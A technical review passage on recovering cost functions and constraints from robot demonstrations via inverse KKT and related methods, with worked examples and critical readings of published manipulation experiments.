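Someone has to decide which features to enforce as constraints. Englert and colleagues choose those that have the same value in every demonstration and leave the rest in the cost. If a teacher opens a door from several starting positions, the offset between gripper and handle is the same each time, so it becomes a constraint.

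Other constraints come from knowledge of the task. An equality constraint keeps a door still until the robot moves it, and an inequality constraint lets a box move only in the direction the fingers push it. Further inequalities keep the arm within its joint limits and away from obstacles.

The rule requires exactly equal values, which real recordings almost never contain, so in practice it needs a tolerance. With few demonstrations, irrelevant features can then pass by chance. Suppose ten irrelevant features vary independently between demonstrations, each with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the tolerance is 5 mm. The chance that at least one passes is 44 per cent with two demonstrations and about 3 per cent with three. Englert and colleagues used two demonstrations for each of their real-robot tasks.

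The rule can also turn a habit into a requirement. If the teacher always holds her elbow at the same height, elbow height becomes a constraint, and the robot may find no feasible motion in a narrow space. With a cost term on elbow height instead, the robot could move its elbow to a different height when it had to.

### How an active limit hides the weights

Inequality constraints cause a different problem, because we have to know whether they are active. Consider a point that solves

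```
minimise over x    w₁(x − 2)² + w₂x²
subject to         x ≤ 1
```

with weights that sum to 1. Without the limit, it would stop at 2w₁. If it stops at 1, stationarity gives λ = 2(w₁ − w₂), and since λ cannot be negative, the demonstration proves only that w₁ ≥ w₂. Someone who barely prefers the target at 2 stops in the same place as someone who cares about nothing else.

Now suppose the camera records 0.98. As with the earlier wall at 0.6, inverse KKT treats the limit as inactive, and it returns w₁ = 0.49. The residual is zero, so the user gets no warning that 0.49 lies outside the range consistent with the true stop. If the true weight is 0.9, the error does little harm while the limit is in place, because the robot stops at 0.98 instead of 1. Without the limit, the robot would still stop at 0.98, but the demonstrator would go to 1.8.

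More recordings do not help. If they scatter evenly around the limit and the method treats them all as free stops, the estimate tends to 0.5 for any true weight above 0.5.

The opposite mistake is less damaging. If the point stops freely at 0.97 but is treated as touching the limit, the method shows only that w₁ is at least 0.485. This bound is correct, but the exact value is lost. A generous tolerance is therefore safer than a strict one, but an overly generous one leaves too little evidence to determine the weights.

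### Penalties in place of limits

Menner and Zeilinger's branch-and-bound method searches for the right set of active limits. In their 2025 work on constraint relaxation, Rickenbach and colleagues avoid having to choose one. They replace each limit with a penalty in the cost, which for the example gives

```
minimise over x    w₁(x − 2)² + w₂x² + ρ max(0, x − 1)
```

The penalty is zero up to the limit and then rises with slope ρ. If w₁ is 0.9, the rest of the cost falls with a slope of 1.6 at the limit, so any ρ of at least 1.6 keeps the point at exactly 1. With ρ = 1, the point would stop at 1.3. Control engineers call this penalty exact, because a finite slope is enough to hold the point at the limit. A squared penalty ρ(x − 1)² is flat at the limit, so the point always goes slightly past it, just as a squared contact cost always leaves a gap.

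The slope has to be at least as large as the constraint's multiplier, which is unknown in the inverse problem. Rickenbach and colleagues therefore estimate ρ along with the weights, with one non-negative ρ for each limit at each time step. At the corner of the penalty they use the slope on the right, so the stationarity equation at x = 1 becomes

```
2 − 4w₁ + ρ = 0
```

This is the original equation with ρ in place of λ. They prove in their equivalence theorem that the penalty version and ordinary inverse KKT always return the same weights when the demonstrations are optimal. The penalty therefore recovers none of the information lost because of the limit, and w₁ can still be anything from 0.5 to 1. The penalty is useful because it can be softened when the data are noisy.

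For noisy data, they replace max(0, g) with its expected value. If the constraint function g has mean μ and the noise in its direction has standard deviation σ, this is

```
Ψ(μ, σ) = σ p(μ/σ) + μ P(μ/σ)
```

where p and P are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The slope of Ψ is P(μ/σ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. Suppose ten recordings average 0.98 and σ is 0.05. The slope is then 0.34, so the penalty still pushes with a force of 0.34ρ at 0.98. Since ρ can be as large as necessary, the data now require only that w₁ be at least 0.49. The true value of 0.9 fits again, and demonstrations or time steps away from the limit can determine it.

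Rickenbach and colleagues point out that the noise level sets the amount of softening, so the user does not have to choose it. However, because Ψ is never exactly zero, even a distant limit could explain any motion if its ρ were large enough. They therefore switch off the penalty where Ψ is at most 0.005, but this cutoff has to suit the noise. With σ = 0.01, Ψ is only 0.004 when the average lies exactly on the limit, so the cutoff would switch off the penalty for a limit that the demonstrator was touching. The derivation also requires normally distributed noise of known size and flat-sided constraints, such as a bound on a joint angle, which excludes constraints on the distance between a bent arm and a post.

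They tested the method in simulation on a spring with a damper, an inverted pendulum and a steered vehicle, each with one input limit and a motion of ten time steps. For comparison, they ran ordinary inverse KKT and a simple fix that treats any recording beyond the limit as touching it. Each experiment used ten noisy demonstrations and was repeated ten times. The table shows the average error in the weights, with noise as a percentage of the mean input:

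| System | Method | 5% noise | 10% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring and damper | Inverse KKT | 4.34 | 4.12 |
| Spring and damper | Simple fix | 0.39 | 1.08 |
| Spring and damper | Softened penalty | 0.48 | 1.34 |
| Pendulum | Inverse KKT | 8.60 | 8.60 |
| Pendulum | Simple fix | 8.50 | 8.59 |
| Pendulum | Softened penalty | 0.86 | 1.70 |
| Vehicle | Inverse KKT | 373 | 435 |
| Vehicle | Simple fix | 3.19 | 66.7 |
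| Vehicle | Softened penalty | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The simple fix did slightly better on the spring, though the difference is well within the variation between runs. The fix does not help with recordings that fall short of the limit. In the example above, recordings of 0.98 and 1.02 would still give w₁ = 0.5.

The pendulum's true weights are 10, 5 and 7. Ordinary inverse KKT's error of 8.60 equals the length of the vector (0, 5, 7), so it probably returned zero for the second and third weights every time. With noise of only 0.01 per cent, all three methods were accurate. In theory, even that little noise makes every limit look inactive, so the solver presumably treated points within its numerical tolerance of a limit as being on it.

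The penalty method was also robust to a wrong model. When the assumed vehicle length was off by up to 5 per cent, the method's error at 5 per cent noise rose to 0.61, while the simple fix's error rose to 9.73.

The softened penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Ordinary inverse KKT squares each demonstration's residual, computed with its own multipliers, and then adds the squares, whereas the new method adds the residuals first, with shared multipliers, and squares the sum. Errors with mean zero partly cancel in that sum, which reduces the errors-in-variables bias even where no limit is involved. This averaging can't explain much of the improvement on the spring, because the simple fix did as well without it. For the other two systems, one would have to test the averaging and the softening separately. Sharing multipliers also assumes that all ten recordings show the same optimal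 motion, so demonstrations from different scenes would need separate penalties.

### One motion, two explanations

So far, we have assumed that the constraint functions are known. But a teacher may also avoid things the robot hasn't been told about, such as a fragile glass or the space around a customer. The KKT conditions can help find such constraints, but a cost term can contribute the same gradient as a constraint, so the conditions can't always distinguish the two.

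Suppose a demonstrator goes from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) in two steps and passes through (0, 1) on the way. If she minimises the sum of her squared step lengths, the gradient of that cost at the middle point pₜ is

```
2 (2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ − pₜ₊₁) = (0, 4)
```

Without an additional cost or constraint, the middle point would be at (0, 0), so something must be pushing it upward with a force of 4. It could be an obstacle that reaches up to height 1, which would have a multiplier of 4 if its upper surface is written as the constraint 1 − y ≤ 0. It could also be the cost term (y − 3)², a preference for height 3, whose gradient at height 1 is −4. Both explanations leave a residual of zero.

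A second scene distinguishes the obstacle constraint from the preference for height 3. If the start and goal are both at height 2, the obstacle is out of the way, so with the constraint the middle point stays at height 2. With the preference, it rises to 2.33. A constraint does not affect a motion that stays clear of it, but a cost term usually still does.

### Constraints under an uncertain cost

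In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) consider all the constraints that could explain the demonstrations. They assume that the robot's equations of motion are known, that the cost is known except for some parameters within a given range, and that the unknown constraint belongs to a known family, such as boxes with unknown edges.

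The method looks for constraint parameters, cost parameters and multipliers that satisfy the KKT conditions for every demonstration. Inverse KKT can drop primal feasibility, but this method must keep it because the box's unknown edges appear in it. A point is outside a box if it is beyond at least one face, so the program needs a yes-or-no variable for each face at each time step. Similar variables record which faces the demonstrator touches. Standard solvers can handle the resulting mixed-integer linear program, but solving time can grow quickly with the number of these variables.

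For a box with faces parallel to the axes, moving a face does not change the direction of its constraint gradient, so the program is exact. If the direction is also unknown, the program contains the product of the direction and the unknown multiplier. Chou and colleagues replace this product with a new variable, which relaxes the problem. The relaxed program no longer recovers the parameters, but it can still show that certain places are safe or unsafe.

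It does so by contradiction. To check whether a point is safe, the method adds the requirement that the point be unsafe and runs the program again. If no constraint in the family can then explain the demonstrations, the point must be safe. The reverse test shows whether a point must be unsafe. If both versions have solutions, the demonstrations are not enough to classify the point. These answers are reliable if the family contains the true constraint and every demonstration is exactly locally optimal, because the true constraint is then always among those that explain the demonstrations.

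When the cost is uncertain, recovering a constraint depends on whether some allowed cost explains the motion without it, and the number of cost parameters is a poor guide to this. In one example, demonstrators take a detour around a box. Chou and colleagues first allowed a cost with two weights on squared step lengths, each between −5 and 5. Negative weights favour long paths, which explains the detour without any box, so the method could not certify a single point as safe or unsafe. They then allowed 20 positive weights on various powers of the step lengths. Every such cost penalises long paths, and the method recovered the box completely.

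We learn less about unknown constraints if we assume only that the demonstrations are locally optimal. For some demonstrations, an obstacle as thin as a line explains the motion as well as a thick box does, so the method cannot certify any of the space behind the line as unsafe.

The method worked on larger problems:

- **Robot bartender.** A simulated seven-joint arm serves drinks without hitting the bar, tilting the glass too far or reaching too close to the customer. Five human demonstrations in virtual reality determined 15 unknown parameters in 17.2 seconds, and the safe and unsafe regions matched the true ones.
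- **Quadrotor.** Six computer-generated flights determined 23 parameters in 19.4 seconds, with each of the six cost weights known only to lie between 0.01 and 3. The program found no solution with one building, which showed that it needed a second.

An earlier method, which samples lower-cost trajectories and assumes that they break a constraint, did not learn that the bar top and the cabinet were unsafe. The bartender result is better than the theory guarantees. Human motions are not exactly optimal, so Chou and colleagues had to minimise the violation of the KKT conditions instead of requiring it to be zero. They acknowledge that this removes the guarantee, because the violation does not measure how far a motion is from optimal.

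### Adding one wall at a time

*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, by Papadimitriou and Li, avoids the binary variables but assumes more: linear dynamics, a fully known quadratic cost, and unknown constraints that are linear inequalities of the form cᵀx ≤ d.

If we knew which recorded states touched a wall, we could recover the wall without optimisation, since in three dimensions three non-collinear points determine a plane. Papadimitriou and Li address the case where the contact states are unknown. They minimise the violation of stationarity and complementary slackness by alternating between two constrained least-squares problems, one for the multipliers and one for the walls.

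Each round lowers the objective, but the procedure can settle on a poor solution, so they suggest repeating it from several random starts. Their convergence proof relies on a penalty on the size of the multipliers, but they set that penalty to zero in the simulations. Dropping it probably matters little, because doubling c and d while halving the multiplier doesn't move the wall.

When the number of walls is unknown, the algorithm adds them one at a time and stops when a new wall no longer reduces the residual much. The tests used a two-dimensional system and a simulated Fetch robot arm, each with two walls and eight-step motions. The arm tests also included trajectories that deviated from the planned ones because the simulated physics was more complicated than the linear model. The estimates from these trajectories were still useful. Accuracy is reported in plots.

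With ten demonstrations on the two-dimensional system, Papadimitriou and Li's algorithm identified much more of the safe region than Chou and colleagues' method, and the two wrongly labelled about the same amount of the unsafe region as safe. However, Chou and colleagues' method certifies only what holds under every possible explanation of the demonstrations, and Papadimitriou and Li ran it from just ten query points, each of which yields one box. Their algorithm makes a single estimate of each wall, so it naturally covers a larger area, but it does not indicate which parts of the estimate are certain.

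### Asking for the right demonstration

A demonstration that never touches an unknown constraint gives little information about the constraint's location. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) therefore has the robot choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. The method assumes known dynamics and a demonstrator who minimises the sum of squared steps, but it assumes nothing about the constraint's shape.

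It works in rounds:

1. Find the time steps at which an unknown constraint must be pushing, as at the bend in the two-step path above. The force also gives the direction in which the surface faces.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to these points and directions. This is a probability distribution over functions, so it provides an estimate of the constraint and a measure of uncertainty at every point.
3. Draw several plausible constraints from the distribution and find the most uncertain point on the boundary of each.
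4. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that a short path between them would have to press against the boundary there.
5. Collect the new demonstrations and start again.

The fourth step depends on whether the obstacle bulges outward or curves inward at that point. The robot cannot determine this in advance, so it tries one placement for each case.

Qiu and colleagues checked 2,500 random points against the true constraint for a simulated unicycle with three obstacles. The method misclassified 1, 0 and 11 of them, compared with 53, 22 and 127 when starts and goals were random. For a quadcopter, accuracy was 99.2 per cent, compared with 94.2 per cent for random starts and goals. The counts are more informative than the percentages because most points are far from any boundary and easy to classify. They also report better results on a seven-joint arm, in simulation and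 on hardware, but give no accuracy figures because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

In the algorithm, a solver generates the new demonstrations by minimising the known cost. A human demonstrator might instead leave a margin around the obstacle, and the method would then place the boundary too far out or miss the contact.

### Motions the demonstrator did not choose

The methods above all need a model of the robot's dynamics. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn this model from the demonstrations. They still assume that the reward, the negative of the cost, is known and differentiable. A neural network can represent the constraint, so nobody has to specify its shape.

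The Counterfactual KKT method adds a second source of evidence to the optimality conditions. It slightly changes the demonstrator's actions, uses the learned model to predict the results, and keeps the variations that would have earned more reward. A good demonstrator would have chosen these if they had been allowed, so the network learns to label them as unsafe. In the limit example with w₁ = 0.9, stopping at 1 has a cost of 1.00 and stopping at 1.1 would have had a cost of 0.85, so the robot can infer that 1.1 is probably forbidden without ever going there.

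Zhang and colleagues prove that such a variation must break a constraint if the demonstration is globally optimal and the predictions are exact. They expect neither condition to hold fully in practice, and use the comparison as a rule of thumb. The estimate of what happens after the variation ends also matters, because a motion can gain reward for a few steps and then get stuck.

They first tested the learned dynamics without the neural network, on constraints with one unknown number. A mixed-integer program like that of Chou and colleagues recovered it from a single demonstration:

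| Simulated robot | True value | Recovered value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.048 |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 |
| HalfCheetah | −3.0 | −2.98 |
| BlockedAnt | −3.0 | −2.05 |

The BlockedAnt demonstrations violated the KKT conditions more than the others did. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with the larger error. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour, estimated −1.23 for HalfCheetah and −3.99 for BlockedAnt.

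They tested the neural version on four mazes and measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions (the area in both divided by the area in either). The overlap averaged 0.707 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. For every method, they marked the highest-scoring 15 per cent of the map as unsafe, so the comparison shows which method locates the obstacles better, but not whether either can estimate their size.

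On five simulated robots with more complex bodies, policies trained with the recovered constraint violated the true constraint 34.6 to 96.8 per cent less often than policies trained with ICSDICE. The largest improvement was on a four-legged robot, from 87.5 violating steps in 1,000 to 2.8, although its reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. Where the improvement was smallest, more than 50 violating steps in 1,000 remained, which is far too many if the constraint protects a person.

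It is also unclear how much the KKT part contributes. The full conditions link each time step to the next through the multipliers of the dynamics, but training with this link was numerically unstable, so Zhang and colleagues left it out. Even an optimal motion does not generally satisfy the shortened equations, and the network may adjust the constraint to compensate for the missing term.

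## What has been shown on robot manipulation tasks

Experiments on real tasks can only test the motion that a recovered cost function produces, by planning with it in new scenes and counting how often the robot succeeds. They can't measure the error in the recovered weights, as simulations can, because nobody knows the true cost weights behind a human demonstration such as opening a door. According to *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, the success rate is the most common measure of a robot's performance. Englert and colleagues do not report a success rate for any of their three manipulation tasks.

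### Sliding a box (2017)

In the first task, a simulated two-fingered hand slides a box across a table to a target position and orientation. The hand has ten degrees of freedom and the box adds three, so the planner chooses 13 numbers at each time step. Constraints replace physics by keeping the fingers on the box and letting the box move only in the direction they push it. The simulation has no friction or contact forces, so it can't show whether a real box would follow the planned path.

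Inverse KKT estimated 537 weight parameters from three synthetic demonstrations. It gave weight to smooth joint motion, the box's pose relative to the target, and the poses of the hand and fingertips relative to the box, roughly what an engineer would have chosen. The planner could then slide the box from new positions to new targets. Englert and colleagues show these motions in pictures and videos but do not count successes and failures.

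The inverse KKT paper also compares its method with a black-box form of trajectory fitting. This alternative searches for the cost weights using covariance matrix adaptation. It draws many sets of weights from a normal distribution, plans a motion with each, and shifts the distribution towards the sets whose motions best fit the demonstrations.

| Method | Squared distance from the demonstrations | Computing time |
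| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse KKT | 0.00021 | 49 s |
| Black-box search | 0.00542 | 7,117 s |

Unlike inverse KKT, the black-box search directly minimises the distance reported in this table. Yet the inverse KKT weights, which were also available to the search, fit 26 times better, so the search must have stopped far from the best fit. The accuracy figures are therefore evidence against this search, not against fitting trajectories in general. A likely reason the search fell short is the number of parameters. It has to estimate how all 537 vary together, which takes 144,453 numbers, and it ran for about 4,900 iterations.

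The difference in speed is harder to dismiss. The black-box search completes about 34 iterations in 49 seconds. A search with exact derivatives would do better, but Englert and colleagues did not try one. The demonstrations probably also favoured inverse KKT, because they were planned motions, which satisfy the KKT conditions almost exactly.

### A door and four drawers (2017)

For the other two tasks, Englert and colleagues used a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. They guided its left arm by hand through two door openings from different starting positions, turning the handle first to unlock the door. Visual markers on the door gave its position and angle. The planner had a geometric model of the door and treated the door's angle as an eighth joint, in addition to the arm's seven.

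In a door-opening task, Inverse KKT selected cost terms for the gripper's pose relative to the handle before and after unlocking, the gripper's orientation throughout the opening, and the door's final position. With the resulting cost, the robot opened the door from new starting positions and to new angles.

In the drawer task, the robot's right arm had to close the drawers of a shelf. Englert and colleagues demonstrated the motion on two of the four drawers and supplied nine features and two constraints. The robot then produced closing motions for all four, including the two it had not been shown.

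The paper says the method could "robustly generate" the door motions, but it does not say how many attempts the robot made or how many failed on either task. The experiments also included no other method on the robot and no test of the planner with all weights equal. The missing equal-weights test matters more, because the planner was already given the handle's location, the requirement that the gripper stay on it, and the door's target angle, so it might have opened the door under almost any reasonable weights. The experiments do show that a robot can go from two hand-guided demonstrations to working motions in new scenes, but they do not show how much the recovered weights contributed.

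### Why hand-guided demonstrations might work

In the noise test on a simulated arm, inverse KKT failed once the noise exceeded 2 × 10⁻⁵. A person moving a robot's arm by hand surely departs from the optimal motion by more than that. No one has tested why the door and drawer tasks worked anyway, but there are several plausible reasons.

Contact may leave little for the weights to determine. The arm and door together have eight variables to choose at each time step. If the grip fixes the gripper's position and orientation relative to the handle, it removes six of them, leaving only how far the door has opened and where the elbow is. Bad weights can then spoil the timing or the posture but cannot pull the hand off the handle.

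The features may also conflict only rarely. In the line example, one feature is zero at 0 and the other at 1, so the weights determine where the point stops between them. If both were zero at 1, any positive weights would bring the point there. The gripper's pose before unlocking and the door's final position apply at different times, so the robot can achieve both, and the weights affect only the trade-off with smoothness. A short list of features, such as the nine for the drawers, also leaves fewer weights to get wrong.

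The tasks may also tolerate larger errors than the noise test, which allowed the hand to miss its target by only 1 cm. A door that stops a few degrees early is still open, and a drawer stops by itself when it is shut.

Finally, the errors from a guiding hand are probably slow drifts, unlike the random errors added in the noise test. A 1 mm sway that repeats once a second changes the acceleration by at most 0.04 m/s², compared with the 24 m/s² calculated earlier for independent errors of the same size. Slow errors can still distort the recovered cost function, because the method treats the sway as part of the intended motion.

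Running the door task with equal weights would show whether the recovered weights matter for success. Adding independent noise to the door recordings would show whether the method benefits from smooth errors.

### One demonstration, then practice (2018)

In *Learning Manipulation Skills from a Single Demonstration*, Englert and Toussaint avoid the problem by applying inverse KKT to the robot's own best attempts rather than to the human motion. The robot first improves on one hand-guided demonstration by trial and error to produce these attempts.

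The method splits the objective into a part that a computer can calculate and a part that the robot has to try out. The smoothness of a trajectory is a known formula. The force needed to open a cabinet, and whether the cabinet opens, depend on contacts that are hard to model. Englert and Toussaint assume that success depends only on a few numbers θ that describe the interaction, such as where the fingers hold the handle. The problem is then

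```
minimise over x and θ    J(x) − R(θ)
subject to               h(x, y, θ) = 0
                         S(θ) = 1
```

J is the sum of squared accelerations, R is the negative of the measured force, and S is 1 if the attempt succeeds. The constraint h ties the full trajectory to θ, for instance by requiring the fingers to be at the chosen point on the handle. Learning proceeds as follows:

1. One Gaussian process, fitted to all attempts so far, predicts whether each possible θ will succeed. A second one, fitted only to the successful attempts, predicts the reward.
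2. The robot picks a θ that is likely to improve the reward and succeed, or one on the predicted border between success and failure, where an attempt is most informative.
3. A planner finds a smooth trajectory with this θ, and the robot executes it and records the result.
4. When the attempts stop changing, inverse KKT recovers a cost from the best successful trajectories.

Unlike the 2017 experiments, this work reports how many attempts succeeded. Opening a door, with finger position and finger width as the two numbers in θ, took 40 attempts, of which 26 succeeded. Sliding a joint of a lockbox took 59 attempts, of which 48 succeeded, and 61 minutes without human help. These counts come from the practice phase, in which the robot deliberately tries settings close to failure, so they don't measure how reliable the recovered cost is afterwards.

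Trial and error worked much better when limited to a few parameters. When Englert and Toussaint instead tuned the 96 parameters of a movement primitive on the door task, they saw no noticeable improvement after 150 iterations.

They describe the inverse KKT step only for a cabinet with a rotating knob. Each trajectory consists of 2,200 numbers, and θ has three components: the cabinet's opening angle, the gripper opening and the knob's final angle. The fastest version found its best attempt after 20 iterations. They then used three successful trajectories to learn a cost that worked for new starting positions and door angles, but again report no trial counts. For the door, they refer to their earlier results with several demonstrations.

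Planned trajectories suit inverse KKT, but a cost recovered from them contains little about the teacher's preferences. The trajectories are smooth because the planner minimised acceleration, and the grip is good because the robot tried many grips. The teacher supplied only a starting point. Missing her preferences hardly matters for a robot that only has to open cabinets.

### Sampling around a demonstration (2013)

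Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, had already learned costs for manipulation by sampling instead of differentiating. Their path integral method generates trajectories close to each demonstration and looks for weights under which the demonstration is cheap by comparison. In its simplest form, with samples xₖ, it maximises

```
P(x̂) ≈ exp(−f(x̂, w)) / ( exp(−f(x̂, w)) + Σₖ exp(−f(xₖ, w)) )
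```

This is the maximum-entropy model with a few samples replacing the sum over all trajectories. Suppose the demonstrator on the line stops at 0.75 and one sample stops at 0.65. Under equal weights, the demonstration has a cost of 0.3125 and the sample has a cost of 0.2725, so the sample is evidence against equal weights. Under the true weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the demonstration has the lower cost.

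The samples lie close to the demonstration, so the method, like inverse KKT, requires only that the demonstration be locally optimal. It also selects features by penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty works because the likelihood does not fix that sum, as the normalisation in inverse KKT does.

Kalakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two problems. The first was redundancy resolution. A seven-joint arm can usually hold its hand in the same pose with many elbow positions, and the learned cost determines which one it uses. The second was planning motions for grasping and manipulation. They report better results than earlier algorithms in high-dimensional problems. Their work predates inverse KKT, and Englert and colleagues discuss it without running it, so there is no direct comparison. Englert and colleagues note that methods of this type need no internal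 model of the environment, which can be hard to obtain.

### Predicting how a person moves an object (2021)

A robot that handles an object together with a person can use a recovered cost to predict the person's next movement. In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control With Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2021) tested this with three people and a chain of three wooden links. A robot arm held one end of the chain, moved it and stopped. The person then moved the handle at the other end until two of the chain's joints were at marked angles. Each person did this 15 times.

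The cost penalises the squared distance from the two target angles and the squared speeds of the shoulder and elbow joints. Menner and colleagues did not know the limits on each person's movement, so they started with candidate limits set around all the angles, speeds and accelerations they observed. They then solved a KKT residual problem and kept the limits with large multipliers. For all three people, only shoulder limits were kept.

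Menner and colleagues used only the first 1.2 seconds of each movement, because after that people began to make small corrections that a planned optimal motion would not contain. They added the recorded state at the cutoff as a constraint, so that the cutoff is not treated as the end of the motion. The constraint has its own multipliers, which account for the rest of the movement.

To test the predictions, they left out one movement at a time and trained on the other 14. The table shows the average error over the arm's and the object's joint angles:

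| Person | Own model, no limits | Own model, with limits | Another person's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96° | 0.78° | 2.39° to 3.23° |
| 2 | 3.26° | 2.45° | 3.59° to 3.99° |
| 3 | 1.87° | 1.56° | 1.91° to 2.22° |

The shoulder limits reduced the average error by 17 to 25 per cent, and each person's own model predicted them best. However, the limits come from the range of observed movement, so they may reflect a missing cost term, such as discomfort, rather than a hard physical limit.

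The small errors are also less impressive than they look, because the planning problem used for the predictions fixes the arm and object at their recorded positions at the start and at 1.2 seconds. The model only has to fill in the path between them. Menner and colleagues do not compare its predictions with a simple interpolation between the same two positions.

For the third person, the recovered weights on the target angles are around 10⁻⁶, while those on joint speed sum to 1. With such weights, the arm in a one-joint version of the model would take minutes to approach the target unless its end position were fixed. So the model can describe her path well even though its cost explains almost nothing about why she moves to the target.

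### Constraints from video (2026)

All these experiments relied on joint sensors, markers or simulation, whereas *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* starts from colour and depth video. Existing vision networks outline the objects in the first frame, select distinctive points on them and track these keypoints through the video. The 3D positions of the keypoints and object centres replace the robot's joint angles as the state.

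The method trains a neural network to predict the next positions of such points from their current positions and the control input, because they have no ready-made equation of motion, especially on a rope. Differentiating the network gives the gradients required for the stationarity equations.

The unknowns are mainly constraints. A typical one keeps a keypoint p at a minimum distance from an object's centre c, written ρ − ‖p − c‖² ≤ 0 with an unknown ρ. Others limit how far an object may tilt. Since tracking, prediction and demonstrator are all imperfect, the method solves a relaxed problem:

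```
minimise      Σ over demonstrations of  ‖∇L‖₁ + β ‖s‖₁
subject to    the learned dynamics hold up to an error s, with every |sₜ| ≤ ε
              the constraints, the signs of the multipliers and
              complementary slackness hold exactly
```

The solver chooses the thresholds, the multipliers and the errors s. Binary variables enforce complementary slackness, as in the method of Chou and colleagues, and can also determine when one stage of a task ends and the next begins. Learning took 2.3 to 5.4 seconds in all experiments. The planner then adds a safety margin for the network's prediction errors.

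On real robot arms, every trial kept to the learned constraints, avoided the obstacles and reached its goal:

| Task | Trials | Error in the learned clearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying a cup upright past an obstacle | 5 | 4.5 cm |
| Pulling a rope past an obstacle with two arms | 6 | 2.9 cm |
| Lifting a cup, pouring and putting it down | 5 | 2.0 cm |
| Turning a hammer and placing it on a shelf | 5 | 0.4 cm |

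These are the clearest hardware results in this section, but the samples are small. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The simulated cup task had 1,000 trials and three other methods for comparison. All four always reached the goal:

| Method | Kept the learned clearance | Avoided the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
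| Keypoint constraints | 100% | 100% |
| ReKep (constraints proposed by a vision-language model) | 64.9% | 97.7% |
| K-VIL (imitates keypoint movements) | 63.5% | 97.1% |
| MBIRL (learns a cost without constraints) | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Avoiding the obstacle is the fairer measure, because only the first method plans with the learned clearance. It avoided the obstacle about two or three percentage points more often than ReKep and K-VIL. MBIRL did far worse, which fits the argument for hard constraints, but MBIRL learns costs for reaching a goal and may have had no term for the obstacle. In 100 simulated trials of the rope task, which was harder, the keypoint method avoided the obstacle 92 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ReKep.

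The method tolerates noise much better than inverse KKT did in its noise test. Shifting the rope's keypoints and the obstacle's centre by up to 5 mm changed the learned clearance of 38 cm by only about 1 mm. One reason is that a clearance depends directly on how close the demonstrator came to the obstacle, whereas cost weights depend on gradients that magnify errors. The result is encouraging for learning constraints, but it does not show that the same recordings could determine a cost.

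Most of the experiments fixed the cost as the squared movement of the keypoints. The rope task estimated the cost weights, within a range of 0.9 to 1.1, and returned 0.9 for every keypoint. After rescaling, this matches the true, equal weights, but a solver would tend to push all the weights to the lower limit anyway, because smaller weights also shrink the residual. A navigation test with a simulated car is more informative. Given three candidate costs, the method assigned a weight of 1 to the true one and weights of 0.063 and 0 to the others.

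In a simulated knot-tying task, the solver also had to choose among three possible sequences of stages. It picked the right one, but that sequence's residual was less than 1 per cent below the next best, so a little noise could have changed the choice.

### Recovering a cost or learning a policy

Many robots now learn from demonstrations without recovering a cost function. In behaviour cloning, a neural network learns to map what the robot observes directly to the teacher's action. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning*, describe a recent shift towards policies based on diffusion and flow matching, which turn random noise into a sequence of actions, and autoregressive policies, which produce actions one after another.

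*Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* classifies both behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as branches of imitation learning. A cloned policy needs no hand-written features or planner, but a recovered objective may transfer better to new scenes and even to a different body. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that an expert's best policy may not be the best for a robot with different dynamics or abilities.

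The two approaches also require different work from their users. The survey counts data collection among the main bottlenecks in robot manipulation, because recording real robots is expensive. Englert and colleagues needed two demonstrations per task, but also a geometric model and a list of features. None of the experiments above compares a KKT-based method with a modern cloned policy on the same task, so it is unclear how many recordings the model and features save.

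An engineer has to supply the following before a KKT-based method can learn anything:

| Method | Cost terms and constraints | Model of the scene | Tracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Englert and colleagues | Candidate features, contacts, joint limits, collision limits | Geometry and joints of the robot and the door or drawers | Visual markers on the objects |
| Englert and Toussaint | The same, plus the interaction parameters and a test for success | The same, without a model of contact forces | Markers and a force sensor |
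| Menner and colleagues | Target angles and a quadratic cost | Joints of the person's arm and of the object | Motion-capture markers |
| Keypoint constraints | Usually the cost, and the types of relation to consider | Learned from recordings, or assumed for human videos | A calibrated depth camera and existing vision networks |

The keypoint method needs no markers and less modelling. The recordings for the two tasks taught by human video contain no control inputs, so the researchers assumed a simple model in which the inputs set the velocities directly. Someone also has to list the relations that could matter. If a cup must stay out of a customer's reach but the list contains only distances to the obstacle, the robot cannot learn that rule from any number of videos.
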